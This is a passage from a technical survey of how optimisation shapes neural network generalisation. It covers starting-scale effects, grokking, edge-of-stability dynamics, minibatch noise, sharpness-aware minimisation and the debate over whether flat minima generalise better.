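A run that stops at t = 2 has learned the first mode completely and only 5% of the second. Stopping early therefore acts as a regulariser, though nothing in the loss penalises complexity. If the weaker mode comes entirely from noise in the training labels, stopping at t = 2 leaves a squared error of about 0.003 in the two strengths, whereas training to the end leaves an error of 1. If the weaker mode is real, stopping at t = 2 leaves an error of 0.90 and training to the end leaves none. Stopping early helps only when the strong patterns are the ones that carry over to new data. The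 effect depends only on when training stops, since a wide enough network eventually learns every mode.

The order in which modes are learned depends on both depth and a small starting scale. In a one-layer linear network that starts at zero, every mode follows a = s(1 − e^(−t)), so the network has learned 86% of each mode at t = 2. In a two-layer network that starts at a₀ = 0.1, the two modes reach half strength at t = 0.46 and t = 1.10, and the interval between these times is about a quarter as long as it is with a₀ = 0.001.

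Saxe and colleagues found that their formula also approximated learning in linear networks whose small random starting weights did not line up with the modes. A nonlinear network trained on the same task, 32 items with a tree-like set of similarities, behaved much the same, but the researchers warned that the match probably depends on the problem.

### Sparse or spread-out solutions

The same exponential growth can also change the solution that training reaches. *Kernel and Rich Regimes in Overparametrized Models* (Woodworth, Gunasekar and colleagues, 2020) analysed a diagonal linear network, in which each input xᵢ has its own weights, uᵢ and vᵢ. The network predicts Σ βᵢxᵢ, where βᵢ = uᵢ² − vᵢ². Training adjusts u and v, whose entries all start at α, so every βᵢ starts at zero.

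Consider again the single example with input (1, 2) and target 5. Under gradient flow on the squared loss, the coefficients satisfy

β₁ = 2α² sinh(ν) and β₂ = 2α² sinh(2ν),

where ν grows from zero until β₁ + 2β₂ = 5. If α is large, ν stays small, sinh is almost a straight line, and the solution is close to (1, 2), the fit with the smallest Euclidean norm. If α is small, ν has to become large, and the second coefficient grows exponentially at twice the rate of the first. It fits the example before the first has grown much. The end point is (0.92, 2.04) for α = 1, (0.16, 2.42) for α = 0.1 and (0.02, 2.49) for α = 0.01. In the limit it is (0, 2.5), which has the smallest sum of absolute values and which coordinate descent also reached.

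For any number of examples, Woodworth and colleagues proved that if gradient flow reaches an exact fit, it is the one that minimises

Q(β) = α² Σ q(βᵢ/α²), with q(z) = 2 − √(4 + z²) + z · arcsinh(z/2).

For small z, q is close to z²/4, which gives the Euclidean norm. For large z, it grows like |z| log|z|, which approaches the sum of absolute values as α shrinks. The rule for linear models, that gradient descent finds the nearest exact fit, does not apply here because Q is not the distance that u and v travel from their starting point.

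When only a few of the true coefficients are nonzero, say r out of d, the small-α limit needs about r log d examples to generalise, while the large-α limit needs about d. But reaching the small-α limit can require extremely small initial weights. If the input in the example were (1, 1.1), α would have to shrink to about 2 × 10⁻¹¹ before the first coefficient fell to a hundredth of the second. Using three or more layers removes much of this problem, because α then has to be only polynomially small rather than exponentially small.

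Very small starting weights also slow training, since the gradient is close to zero near the origin. Woodworth and colleagues suggest using the largest scale that still generalises. In their experiments with deep nonlinear networks, standard initialisations were right at the edge of the lazy regime, which may be why they work well.

### Grokking as a late change of bias

A network can also begin in the lazy regime and leave it long after fitting the data. In grokking, a network reaches perfect training accuracy while its test accuracy stays near chance, then climbs steeply much later. Lyu, Jin and colleagues (2023), in *Dichotomy of Early and Late Phase Implicit Biases Can Provably Induce Grokking*, reproduced grokking with addition modulo 97. They trained a two-layer ReLU network on 40% of all pairs of numbers, using full-batch gradient descent and a little weight decay. Training accuracy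 reached 100% within a million steps, and test accuracy jumped to 100% at about ten million.

Their explanation combines large starting weights with small weight decay. Let α be the starting scale and λ the strength of the weight decay. At first the network is lazy, so it fits the data with its initial features. Weight decay meanwhile shrinks the weights by a factor of e^(−λt) with almost no change in their direction. The scale αe^(−λt) falls to about 1 at

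t = (log α)/λ,

and the network can then no longer fit the data without changing its features. For α = 100 and λ = 10⁻⁴, this happens after about 46,000 units of time, and halving λ doubles the wait. Lyu and colleagues proved that, as α grows, the switch becomes sharp relative to this time. Shortly before it, the classifier has the maximum margin for its initial features. Shortly after it, the weights satisfy the KKT conditions for the maximum margin of the whole network.

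Whether the switch helps depends on the data. In a diagonal network with 100,000 inputs, only three of which were relevant, the early solution generalised poorly and the late one generalised perfectly. Lyu and colleagues also built a dataset that suits the early bias, with two classes separated by a wide Euclidean margin. On this dataset, the network first reached 100% test accuracy and later fell to nearly 50%, which they call "misgrokking".

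The theorem assumes a smooth homogeneous network, an initial output of zero and a very large starting scale, so it shows just one of the ways to produce grokking. Their modular addition network still generalised eventually without weight decay, but gradually. In *Grokking as the Transition from Lazy to Rich Training Dynamics*, Kumar, Bordelon and colleagues (2023) give a related account that does not rely on weight decay. They expect grokking when training starts in the lazy regime, the initial kernel is poorly aligned with the labels, and the dataset is large enough for the network to generalise eventually but too small for test loss to track training loss throughout.

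Recent work mostly keeps the idea of two stages but disputes what happens during the first. *Two Speeds of Learning* (Chou, Uzdelewicz and colleagues, 2026) measured a network's internal representation separately from its readout, the final layer that turns the representation into an answer. On modular addition, composition of permutations and sparse parity, the representation improved gradually from early in training, while the readout adapted faster and became biased towards the training examples. Feature learning can therefore begin before the jump in test accuracy. This is evidence against a strictly lazy first stage in ordinary grokking experiments, but it does not contradict Lyu and colleagues' theorem, which concerns the limit of very large starting weights. Chou and colleagues also attribute a well-known example of grokking on MNIST digits to an unusual training recipe that damages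 the representation early on.

*First-Passage Prediction of Grokking Delay* (2026) assumes that rich features already exist when the network has memorised its training set. It calls this compatible with the lazy-to-rich account, but Kumar and colleagues place the important feature learning after training loss is low, so the two disagree about what happens between memorisation and generalisation. The role of weight norm is also unsettled. In *The Norm-Separation Delay Law of Grokking* (2026), the delay grows with the logarithm of the ratio between the norms of the memorising and generalising solutions, much like the log α in Lyu and colleagues' formula. *What Can Grokking Teach Us About Learning Under Nonstationarity?* (2025) points out that the smaller norm could be a result of generalisation rather than its cause, because a network may first find an efficient general solution, which then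 lets weight decay reduce the norm without harming accuracy.

### How long the starting scale matters in practice

These results would have little bearing on the networks people use if ordinary training erased the effect of the starting scale. Das, Beneventano and colleagues (2026), in *Do Deep Networks Forget Initialization?*, trained ResNets on CIFAR-10 from 25 starting scales, the largest 25 times the smallest. The table gives the difference in test accuracy between the best and worst scales for a nine-layer ResNet with batches of 128.

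| Training procedure | Difference in test accuracy (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| SGD, learning rate 0.001 | 26.5 |
| Adam, learning rate 0.001 | 4.3 |
| AdamW, learning rate 0.001 | 4.7 |
| Muon, learning rate 0.001 | 4.0 |
| Tuned SGD: learning rate 0.1, momentum, weight decay, augmented images | 0.0 |

With the low learning rate, SGD exceeded 99.5% training accuracy at every scale, and extending training from 300 to 5,000 epochs barely changed the difference. This suggests that the starting scale affects which solution SGD finds rather than how long it takes to find it. The tuned procedure also had the highest test accuracy in the study, 94.2%.

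A model with two weights, p and q, and output pqx shows why more epochs do not help. Gradient flow preserves p² − q² exactly, so the weights still depend on their starting point however long training lasts. Weight decay shrinks this quantity at a rate set by λ, as it shrinks the starting scale in grokking. The finite steps of minibatch SGD reduce it much more slowly, in proportion to the squared learning rate divided by the batch size. Adam does not preserve it even approximately, and changes it in proportion to the learning rate itself. The total shrinkage from weight decay depends on λ times the sum of all learning rates. In the ResNet trained with SGD, a difference of 17.4 points remained when this product was 0.94, but less than one point remained when it was 4.7.

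The starting scale is therefore most likely to matter when steps are small, batches are large and weight decay is weak, the conditions closest to gradient flow. Das and colleagues tested only one dataset and networks with batch normalisation, which rescales each layer's outputs and so cancels much of the direct effect of weight size. They did not study μP or language models, where other work has found that the random seed can affect both pretraining and fine-tuning.

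## How large steps and minibatch noise push training toward low curvature

Unlike gradient flow, practical training takes steps large enough to overshoot and computes gradients from small batches. Both make the weights fluctuate, and in many settings the fluctuations drive training away from regions where the loss has high curvature. Good evidence supports this effect, but researchers dispute how much it contributes to generalisation.

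### The stability limit

Close to a minimum, the loss along one direction is about ½λe², where e is the distance from the minimum and λ is the curvature. The gradient is λe, so one step of gradient descent changes the distance to

e − ηλe = (1 − ηλ)e.

If the curvature λ exceeds 2/η, the factor 1 − ηλ is below −1, and each step overshoots the minimum and lands farther from it than before. With a learning rate of η = 0.1, the limit is 20. A curvature of 19 multiplies the weight's displacement from the minimum by −0.9 at each step, so the weight zigzags into the minimum. A curvature of 21 multiplies the displacement by −1.1, so it grows more than a hundredfold in 50 steps.

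In a model with many weights, the Hessian (the matrix of second derivatives) describes the curvature. On a quadratic loss, gradient descent along each eigenvector of the Hessian behaves like a separate one-dimensional problem. The largest eigenvalue, called the sharpness, therefore determines whether gradient descent is stable.

Exact fits to the same data can differ in sharpness. Suppose a model with weights u and v outputs uvx and trains on one example with x = 1 and target 1. The loss is ½(uv − 1)², so every point on the curve uv = 1 is a minimum. At each minimum, the Hessian has an eigenvalue of 0 along the curve and u² + v² across it. With a step size of η = 0.1, the minimum (1, 1) is stable because its sharpness is only 2. The minimum (5, 0.2) has sharpness 25.04, so a small error in the output near it grows by a factor of about 1.5 per step.

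Gradient descent that starts beside the unstable minimum, at (5, 0.21), does not diverge:

| Step | Output uv | Loss | Sharpness of the minimum that gradient flow would reach from here |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.05 | 0.001 | 25.0 |
| 4 | 1.26 | 0.03 | 25.0 |
| 8 | 2.28 | 0.82 | 24.7 |
| 12 | 5.09 | 8.38 | 19.0 |
| 16 | 1.25 | 0.03 | 12.8 |
| 20 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 12.8 |

Gradient flow preserves u² − v², as in the model pqx, so it would converge to the minimum where u² − v² has its starting value, however sharp that minimum is. A finite step multiplies u² − v² by exactly 1 − η²(uv − 1)². This factor is almost 1 while the error is small, but it drops well below 1 during the large oscillations. The weights settle near (3.57, 0.28).

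The final sharpness of 12.8 is far below the limit of 20. Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2022) note in *Understanding Edge-of-Stability Training Dynamics with a Minimalist Example* that this gap is common in matrix factorisation, of which this model is the smallest case, whereas deep networks tend to end just below 2/η. They built a simple function on which training ends just below the limit, as it does in deep networks, and analysed its dynamics rigorously. The difference arises partly because something keeps pushing the sharpness back up in deep networks.

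### Rising sharpness and the edge of stability

Cohen, Kaur and colleagues (2021), in *Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability*, trained networks with full-batch gradient descent and tracked their sharpness. The sharpness tended to rise while it was below 2/η, which they called progressive sharpening, and then hovered at or just above 2/η. From then on, the loss rose on some steps but kept falling over longer periods. They found this regime, the edge of stability, in fully connected and convolutional networks, in standard image classifiers trained on all of CIFAR-10, and in a Transformer trained on a small collection of Wikipedia text.

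Steps small enough to avoid the edge of stability are impractical. When Cohen and colleagues trained a VGG network on CIFAR-10 with a close approximation of gradient flow, its sharpness rose from about 6 to 2,228. To remain stable throughout, gradient descent would need a learning rate below 0.0009 and at least 16,622 steps. With a learning rate of 0.16, training took 329 steps.

In another experiment, the sharpness had been hovering near 200 when the learning rate was lowered from 2/200 to 2/300 in the middle of training. The sharpness immediately began rising again until it reached the new limit of 300. This is good evidence that the learning rate holds the sharpness down, since a sharpness that had levelled off for some other reason would not have risen when the learning rate changed. Momentum changes the limit. For the standard form with momentum parameter β, the limit on a quadratic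 is (2 + 2β)/η, or 3.8/η for the common choice β = 0.9, and the measured sharpness levelled off at the predicted value in each run.

Sharpness does not always rise. Very wide networks in the lazy regime sharpen less, because their Hessian barely changes. With the cross-entropy loss that most classifiers use, sharpness typically falls late in training, because the loss flattens as the margins grow. No accepted theory explains why progressive sharpening happens.

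### Self-stabilisation

On a quadratic loss, training above the limit would diverge. Damian, Nichani and Lee (2022) explained in *Self-Stabilization* why networks recover. They used the third derivative of the loss, which describes how the curvature changes as the weights move.

A loss with two weights shows the mechanism:

L(x, y) = ½yx² − εy, with a small ε > 0.

This is a valley whose floor is the line x = 0. The curvature across the valley is y, and the term −εy makes the floor slope down towards larger y, so progress along the floor leads into a narrower valley. Gradient descent updates the weights by

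x ← (1 − ηy)x and y ← y + η(ε − ½x²).

With η = 0.3 and ε = 0.01, the stability limit is y = 6.67. While x is close to zero, y rises by 0.003 per step. Once y passes 6.67, x flips sign at every step and grows. When |x| exceeds √(2ε), about 0.14, the term −½x² outweighs ε and y starts to fall. After y drops below 6.67, the oscillations die down and the cycle can begin again.

Damian and colleagues showed that the same feedback operates for general losses. Let x be the displacement along the Hessian's top eigenvector and y the amount by which sharpness exceeds 2/η. A third-order expansion of the loss gives

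x ← −(1 + ηy)x and y ← y + η(α − ½βx²).

Here α = −∇L · ∇S is the rate at which following the negative gradient raises the sharpness S, and β = ‖∇S‖². The cubic part of the loss brings sharpness down by adding ½x²∇S to the gradient, so every oscillating step is also a small step of gradient descent on the sharpness. After a change of variables, the equations become the classical predator-prey model, with sharpness as the prey and the oscillations as the predators.

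Averaged over these cycles, gradient descent minimises L subject to S ≤ 2/η. The loss has no curvature term, so this constraint is an implicit bias. It belongs to the selection route because it rules out the sharper of the available fits. The proof assumes that progressive sharpening continues and that only one eigenvalue is at the limit, but real networks often have several at the limit at once.

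### The central flow

Cohen, Damian and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Optimization in Deep Learning with Central Flows*, describe the averaged path directly and leave out the individual oscillations. Over a few steps x averages to zero, but x² does not. If σ² is the average of x², the average gradient is ∇L + ½σ²∇S. The averaged weights then follow the central flow,

dw/dt = −η[∇L(w) + ½σ²∇S(w)].

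When the sharpness is below 2/η, σ² is zero and the equation reduces to gradient flow. At the limit, σ² must be exactly large enough to stop the sharpness from rising further, which requires

σ² = 2(−∇L · ∇S)/‖∇S‖².

In the valley example this gives σ² = 2ε, matching the amplitude at which y stops rising. When several directions are unstable, a covariance matrix of the oscillations replaces σ², and the flow penalises the curvature in all of them.

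In the equation, a larger learning rate η moves the weights along their path faster and also lowers the maximum sharpness the path can reach. Doubling η halves that maximum, so runs with the original and doubled rates can end at different solutions no matter how long the slower one continues. The loss along the central flow never increases, even when the loss of the actual weights rises and falls. With one unstable direction, the oscillations add about σ²/η to the average loss.

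Cohen and colleagues tested the central flow on six architectures: a convolutional network, a ResNet, a Vision Transformer, an LSTM, a Transformer and Mamba, a recent sequence model. The image models trained on part of CIFAR-10 and the sequence models on a sorting task. The real weights generally stayed close to the central flow but kept moving further from gradient flow. The central flow also predicted the size of the oscillations in each unstable direction, although the oscillations looked erratic.

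The derivation is heuristic and covers only full-batch training without momentum. The predictions become less accurate at very large learning rates, with non-smooth components such as ReLU, and with cross-entropy loss. Calculating the flow takes so much compute that the tests had to use small networks and datasets.

*The Multiple Timescales of Gradient Descent on the Edge of Stability* (Berthier, 2026) begins to give the central flow a firmer mathematical basis. It considers losses of the form g + εh, where g forms a valley with steep walls and εh is a gentle slope along its floor. As ε shrinks, three timescales separate. The weights bounce between the walls at every step, the sharpness cycles over about 1/√ε steps, and the weights travel along the floor over about 1/ε steps. For ε = 0.0001, these are 1, 100 and 10,000 steps. In the limit, the motion along the floor is the central flow. Berthier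 derives this by matching terms of equal size, without bounding the error, and so presents it as a well-supported conjecture.

Berthier also notes that the prediction can fail on artificial examples. In the valley loss above, x shrinks almost to zero while y climbs, so y can rise far beyond the limit before the oscillations become large enough to stop it. A small extra slope in the x direction keeps x away from zero and prevents this.

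Other models capture more detail than the central flow. *Edge Flow* (2026) models the size of the oscillations with a separate differential equation. The oscillations then lag behind the sharpness, which reproduces the overshoot at the start of the edge of stability, whereas the central flow holds the sharpness at 2/η. *Rod Flow* (2026) tracks gradient descent more closely than the central flow on a two-weight loss where training starts at a minimum that is too sharp. Both are refinements, because the central flow already follows the long-run path well on networks.

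The edge of stability also affects which features a network learns. *Understanding the Evolution of the Neural Tangent Kernel* (2025) stopped the central flow at various points and continued with gradient flow. In several architectures, the network's tangent kernel then aligned less with the labels than it did when training stayed on the central flow. Large steps therefore seem to strengthen the kind of feature learning that separates rich from lazy training, although alignment with the training labels does not guarantee accuracy on new data.

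### Adaptive optimizers at the edge

For optimizers that scale each weight's step separately, the relevant curvature is that of the Hessian scaled the same way. Cohen and colleagues derived a central flow for RMSProp, which is Adam without momentum. The largest eigenvalue of the scaled Hessian hovers around 2, while the ordinary sharpness can change.

RMSProp can return to stability in two ways. Oscillations lower the curvature, as in gradient descent, and they also make the gradients larger, which causes RMSProp to shorten its steps. In a simplified version with one step size for all weights, the step size settles at 2/S, the largest stable value for the current sharpness S. The learning rate that the user sets then controls only how strongly the flow penalises sharpness, not how long the steps are. A higher learning rate often slows training at first and speeds it up later, because the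 weights reach flatter regions where longer steps are stable. When Cohen and colleagues removed the curvature penalty from the RMSProp flow, the weights moved into sharper regions and the loss fell more slowly in the long run. Low curvature can therefore help optimisation even if it doesn't improve generalisation.

### What minibatch noise adds

With minibatches, the sharpness of the full loss usually stays below 2/η, and smaller batches keep it lower. Liao, Kolomvaki and Kyrillidis (2026), in *SGD at the Edge of Stability*, extended self-stabilisation to explain why. Let σ_u² be the variance of the gradient noise along the top eigenvector. The average of x² then changes at each step to

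(1 + ηy)²x² + η²σ_u².

Noise adds to the oscillations at every step, so they can remain steady only if the first term shrinks them, which requires y to be negative. The sharpness equation still requires an average x² of 2α/β. Putting the two together gives

S ≈ 2/η − ηβσ_u²/(4α).

The variance is roughly inversely proportional to the batch size, so halving the batch doubles the gap if nothing else changes. With the full batch, the gap disappears. Liao and colleagues found that the formula agreed well with measurements on several networks trained on CIFAR-10. The formula treats the fluctuations in x and y as independent, and the accompanying theorem assumes a single unstable direction and limited noise.

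Andreyev and Beneventano had earlier found that batch sharpness does hover near 2/η under SGD. Batch sharpness is the curvature of each minibatch's own loss in the direction of its own gradient, averaged over batches. *Momentum Further Constrains Sharpness at the Edge of Stochastic Stability* (2026) extends the result to SGD with momentum. Destabilising changes to the training settings produced a temporary spike in the loss, whereas stabilising changes did not, as expected if training sits at a stability boundary. *A Journey to the Edge of Stability* (2026) treats optimizers more generally as filters on the gradient and finds that the threshold shifts by a factor that depends on the filter.

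### Drift along the minima

Noise can also lower curvature far below the stability limit by slowly moving the weights along a connected set of minima. The clearest results concern label noise, where training adds fresh random errors to the labels at every step. In the model uvx, suppose the target is 1.5 or 0.5 with equal probability. The rule for u² − v² still holds, with the noisy target in place of 1, but the weights now keep moving even after they reach the curve uv = 1. Every step shrinks u² − v² slightly. With η = 0.01 and a start at (5, 0.2), u² − v² takes roughly 25,000 steps to halve, even though the initial curvature, 5² + 0.2², is already far below the limit of 200. Halving the learning rate makes the drift four times slower. Eventually, the weights fluctuate around one of the flattest minima, (1, 1) or (−1, −1).

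Blanc and colleagues proved a general version for the squared loss, as Li, Wen and Lyu recount in *Adam Reduces a Unique Form of Sharpness* (2025). They showed that SGD with label noise leaves a minimum unless the trace of the Hessian, the sum of its eigenvalues, is no higher there than at neighbouring minima. In 2021, Damian, Ma and Lee extended the result to constant learning rates and a wide class of smooth losses. Later work described the whole drift, which takes steps proportional in number to 1/η², and showed that momentum does not change where it leads.

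Li and colleagues found that, with label noise, Adam drifts towards minima that lower the sum of the square roots of the Hessian's diagonal entries, rather than their plain sum, the trace. In a diagonal linear network with coefficients βᵢ = uᵢ² − vᵢ² and inputs of equal variance, the lowest trace for given coefficients is proportional to Σ|βᵢ|, while the lowest value of Adam's measure is proportional to Σ√|βᵢ|. The coefficients (1, 1) and (2, 0) both give Σ|βᵢ| = 2, but Σ√|βᵢ| is 2 for the first pair and about 1.41 for the second, so Adam favours the sparse pair. In experiments, Adam recovered sparse coefficients from less data than SGD needed. It had no such advantage in deep matrix factorisation, where the true solution has low rank but need not be sparse.

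These results hold close to a set of minima, with small learning rates and very long training. Over shorter periods, Adam may work against low sharpness. Cattaneo and colleagues argued in 2024 that full-batch Adam does this when its average of squared gradients has a longer memory than its average of gradients, which is the case with the usual settings. Li and colleagues consider the two accounts complementary because their own includes noise and covers a longer period.

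Ordinary minibatch noise has a more limited effect on exact fits. If a network fits every example exactly and the labels do not change, every example's squared-loss gradient is zero, so the noise can move the weights only before training reaches the fit. For diagonal linear networks, Pesme and colleagues showed in 2021 that a continuous-time model of SGD reaches the fit that gradient flow would have reached from a smaller starting scale α. This smaller scale shrinks exponentially with the training loss summed along the path, so slower convergence gives sparser solutions. Minibatch noise can therefore provide some of the benefit of very small starting weights without their slow start.

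### The gradient-norm penalty

Barrett and Dherin (2020) found another bias by asking which smooth flow best matches gradient descent with small but finite steps. Running gradient flow from θ for a time η leads, up to terms of order η², to

θ − η∇L + ½η²H∇L,

where H is the Hessian. Gradient descent lands at θ − η∇L. Since H∇L equals half the gradient of ‖∇L‖², gradient flow on the modified loss

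L + (η/4)‖∇L‖²

makes up the difference. For the loss ½(uv − 1)², the squared gradient norm is (uv − 1)²(u² + v²). The penalty thus favours small u² + v² on the way to a fit, but it is zero at every minimum, so it cannot move the weights from one exact fit to another.

Smith and colleagues derived the corresponding penalty for SGD, which averages the squared gradient norms of the individual minibatches. This average exceeds the squared norm of the full gradient by the variance between minibatch gradients, so SGD also favours regions where those gradients are similar. An explicit penalty on the gradient norm can have a similar effect, and Geiping and colleagues used one in full-batch training to match the accuracy of small-batch SGD.

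The approximation works only for small steps. Cohen and colleagues found that the modified flow was only slightly more accurate than plain gradient flow in the stable regime and failed at the edge of stability, where most of the difference between gradient flow and gradient descent arises. For practical learning rates, the central flow describes full-batch training better.

### Does low curvature improve generalisation?

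The idea that flat minima generalise well predates these mechanisms. Hochreiter and Schmidhuber argued in 1997 that weights at a flat minimum need less precision, so the network can be described more briefly, and that networks with shorter descriptions should generalise better. Interest revived in 2016, when Keskar and colleagues compared networks trained with small batches and with batches containing a tenth of the training set. Both fitted the training data about equally well, but the large-batch networks ended at sharper minima and had lower test accuracy, by up to about five percentage points. Batch size affects much more about training than the final sharpness, however, so the experiment does not establish that sharpness caused the difference in accuracy.

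Dinh and colleagues raised a more basic objection in 2017. In a ReLU network, one can multiply the weights entering a hidden neuron by a positive number c and divide the weights leaving it by c without changing the network's output. This rescaling does change the Hessian, and a suitable c makes the sharpness arbitrarily large. The loss ½(uv − 1)² is the simplest case. At every minimum, the model returns its input unchanged, so moving from (5, 0.2) to (1, 1) lowers the sharpness from 25.04 to 2 without changing any predictions.

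Normalisation layers cause a similar problem. If they make the output independent of the overall size of some weights, doubling those weights divides their curvature by four without changing the function. Pascanu, Lyle and colleagues (2025) mention such networks in *Optimizers Qualitatively Alter Solutions And We Should Leverage This* as a particular reason to doubt that flatness is well defined. With cross-entropy loss, a classifier can also lower its curvature just by becoming more confident in answers that are already correct.

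The objection shows that raw sharpness alone cannot determine how well a network generalises, but sharpness may still be a useful indicator among networks produced by ordinary training, which do not have arbitrary rescalings. In 2019, Jiang and colleagues trained thousands of convolutional networks with different settings and compared more than 40 possible predictors of the generalisation gap. Measures based on sharpness were among the best, particularly when they accounted for the size of each weight, while many measures based on norms did poorly.

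In 2023, however, Andriushchenko and colleagues found that sharpness did not correlate well with generalisation in larger models, using sharpness measures that many of the rescalings leave unchanged. They tested image classifiers trained from scratch and fine-tuned versions of CLIP, a model of images and text, and BERT, a language model. Sharpness correlated better with training settings such as the learning rate, and in several cases the sharper models did better on out-of-distribution data. The earlier correlations may therefore have arisen partly because a high learning rate lowers sharpness and improves generalisation through separate mechanisms.

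An experiment that lowers sharpness deliberately can test causation more directly. Sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM), which Foret and colleagues introduced in 2020, looks for weights whose whole neighbourhood has low loss. Its objective is

min over w of max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ρ of L(w + δ).

In practice, each step of sharpness-aware minimization first moves the weights a distance ρ uphill along the gradient, computes a second gradient there, and applies that second gradient to the original weights. This doubles the number of gradient computations. Foret and colleagues used the method to improve the test accuracy of many image classifiers, and this improvement is the best practical argument for seeking flat minima.

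But SAM changes more than the final sharpness. On the loss ½(uv − 1)², it also moves the weights towards (1, 1), shrinking u² − v² by a fraction of roughly 2ηρ² per step near the minima, again without improving any prediction. In 2022, Andriushchenko and Flammarion found that SAM's advantage depends on computing the uphill move separately for small groups of examples, and largely disappears when SAM computes a single move for the whole training set. If low sharpness of the full training loss caused the improvement, the single move should work just as well.

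Wen, Li and Ma (2023) gave a theoretical reason for caution about explaining generalisation by low sharpness. They studied two-layer ReLU networks on a task where the label depends on two of the input's coordinates. All of the flattest fits generalise when the network has no bias terms, but adding bias terms makes some of them memorise the training set, and algorithms that minimise sharpness can end at one of these. With both bias terms and a form of layer normalisation, some of the flattest fits still memorise, but the algorithms find solutions that generalise, so low sharpness cannot be the whole explanation in that case.

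Flatness still provably helps in some models. Wu, Wang and Fazel (2025), in *Theoretical Insights on Training Instability in Deep Learning*, present results on matrix sensing, the task of recovering a d × d matrix of low rank r from measurements that are each a weighted sum of its entries. The model writes the matrix as a product LRᵀ, where L and R have far more than r columns. If the number of random measurements is at least a constant times rd, then with high probability every flattest exact fit recovers the true matrix.

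The two-weight loss suggests why this works. For a fixed product uv = m, the minimum of u² + v² is 2|m|. For matrices, the corresponding minimum is twice the sum of the singular values, which tends to be small for low-rank matrices. In the matrix problem, different exact fits represent different matrices, so choosing the flattest fit also chooses a simple matrix. Flatness helps here because it measures a property of the function that matches the task, whereas in the two-weight model it measures only how a single function is divided between two weights.

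Wu and colleagues also fitted a two-layer ReLU network with 1,000 hidden neurons to 30 noisy points on a curve, using learning rates from 0.01 to 0.5. Larger learning rates produced functions with fewer straight pieces, and such functions are less able to fit the noise. They stress that the benefit depends on the data, the loss and the architecture, and that very flat minima can also overfit.

The evidence on language models is mixed. Bahri, Mobahi and Tay reported in 2021 that SAM improved the fine-tuning of T5 models on several benchmarks, with the largest gains when task data was scarce. But Andriushchenko and colleagues found no reason to prefer a fine-tuned BERT model for being flatter. Both findings can hold, because SAM's extra uphill step may improve fine-tuning for reasons other than the low sharpness it was designed to produce.

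## How much of generalisation remains when the optimizer is taken away

A flat minimum occupies more of weight space than a sharp one, so a procedure that picked at random among weights that fit the data would tend to land in flat regions, even without large steps or noise. Perhaps most weight settings that fit the data already generalise, and the optimizer only has to find one of them. *Loss Landscapes are All You Need* (Chiang, Ni and colleagues, 2023) proposed this idea as the volume hypothesis. Under this hypothesis, generalisation comes mainly from the architecture and the data, and any bias of SGD is secondary.

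### The volume argument

Suppose 10,000 weight settings fit a training set, and 9,900 of them compute function A while the other 100 compute function B. A random choice among them yields A with probability 0.99. An optimizer changes that probability only if it doesn't select functions in proportion to their volume in weight space. Gradient descent sometimes departs from that proportion completely. In linear regression from a zero start, it always reaches the minimum-norm fit, which is a single point with no volume. For a deep network with a random start, the probability of A is the share of starting points from which training ends at A, which may or may not be close to A's share of the volume.

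Volume also depends on how the network represents its weights. If a weight w is uniform between 0 and 1, it exceeds 0.5 half the time. If the network instead computes w as u², with u uniform between 0 and 1, w exceeds 0.5 29% of the time, although both versions can express the same functions. The hypothesis is therefore about an architecture together with a distribution over its weights.

*Neural Redshift* (Teney et al., 2024) examined untrained networks and found that uniformly random weights strongly favour functions of some levels of complexity over others. The usual preference for simple functions depends on components such as ReLU activations, residual connections and layer normalisation, and other designs can favour any chosen level. Design choices therefore give simple functions their large volume in weight space, and this bias helps only on tasks with simple answers.

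### Training without minibatch noise

The mildest test removes only the random batches. In *Stochastic Training is Not Necessary for Generalization*, Geiping, Goldblum and colleagues (2021) trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 using the gradient over all 50,000 images at every step. They changed the procedure in stages, and each full-batch row below keeps the changes from the row above.

| Training procedure | Steps | Accuracy on held-out images |
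|---|---|---|
| SGD, batches of 128 | 117,000 | 95.70% |
| Full batch, otherwise the same settings | 300 | 75.42% |
| Ten times as many epochs, gentler learning-rate schedule | 3,000 | 87.36% |
| Gradient clipping, which caps the gradient's length | 3,000 | 93.85% |
| Gradient-norm penalty and a doubled learning rate | 3,000 | 95.54% |
| Penalty on blocks of 32 images instead of 128 | 3,000 | 95.68% |

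Most of the initial gap was an optimisation problem. Longer training and clipping recovered 18 of the 20 points and brought the training loss close to SGD's. The error was still about 6%, against 4% for SGD, so the two methods had reached different solutions at similar loss. Penalising the squared gradient norms of fixed blocks of images, as SGD does implicitly, closed the remaining gap. Adding the same penalty to SGD raised accuracy only to 95.81%, as expected if SGD already has this bias.

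Random batches are therefore unnecessary on this task, but the bias they produce still added about two percentage points of accuracy. The experiment still uses gradient descent, so it cannot show that a randomly chosen network that fits the training data would do as well. Tuning mattered at least as much as the noise from random batches. Without random crops and flips of the images, the modified full-batch method reached 89.17% accuracy, SGD with its default settings 84.32%, and SGD with newly tuned settings 90.07%.

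### Guessing the weights

Huang, Emam and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding Generalization through Visualizations*, trained an image classifier with eleven gradient methods and two gradient-free ones, and every version generalised far better than a linear model. Chiang and colleagues went further with a procedure they called guess and check, which draws every weight uniformly between −1 and 1, tests the network on the training images, and starts again unless every answer is correct.

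Guessing is feasible only on tiny problems. If a random network labelled each of 32 images by coin flip, a perfect fit would take about 4.3 billion guesses on average. Chiang and colleagues therefore used LeNet, a small convolutional network with more than 10,000 weights, and 2 to 32 training images from two classes of MNIST or CIFAR-10. LeNet was large enough to fit the training images and still misclassify the test images, but the guessed networks generalised about as well as networks trained by SGD.

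This result depends on how Chiang and colleagues compared the networks. Larger weights alone can lower the loss, so they normalised the weights and compared only networks with similar normalised loss. They noted that SGD would otherwise do much better, because most guessed networks have higher loss. But a low normalised loss means wide margins, and gradient descent tends to widen margins, so comparing at equal loss removes some of the bias the experiment was meant to measure.

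Peleg and Hein (2024), in *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture*, found a further problem with the original study, whose large starting weights held SGD back. They produced 2,000 LeNets by SGD and 2,000 by guessing, all fitting the same 16 images of the digits 0 and 7. With starting weights between −1 and 1, as in the original study, SGD averaged 83.6% on test images and guessing 82.8%. With a standard, smaller starting scale, SGD reached 96.3%. Guessing did not improve, because rescaling a layer of this network does not change the classes it predicts. The large weights made the network's outputs so confident that the gradients nearly vanished once it fitted the data, and SGD stopped making progress. When Peleg and Hein started SGD from guessed networks that already fitted every training image, test accuracy rose in almost all cases. On these tasks, SGD clearly finds networks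 that generalise better than random ones that fit the same data.

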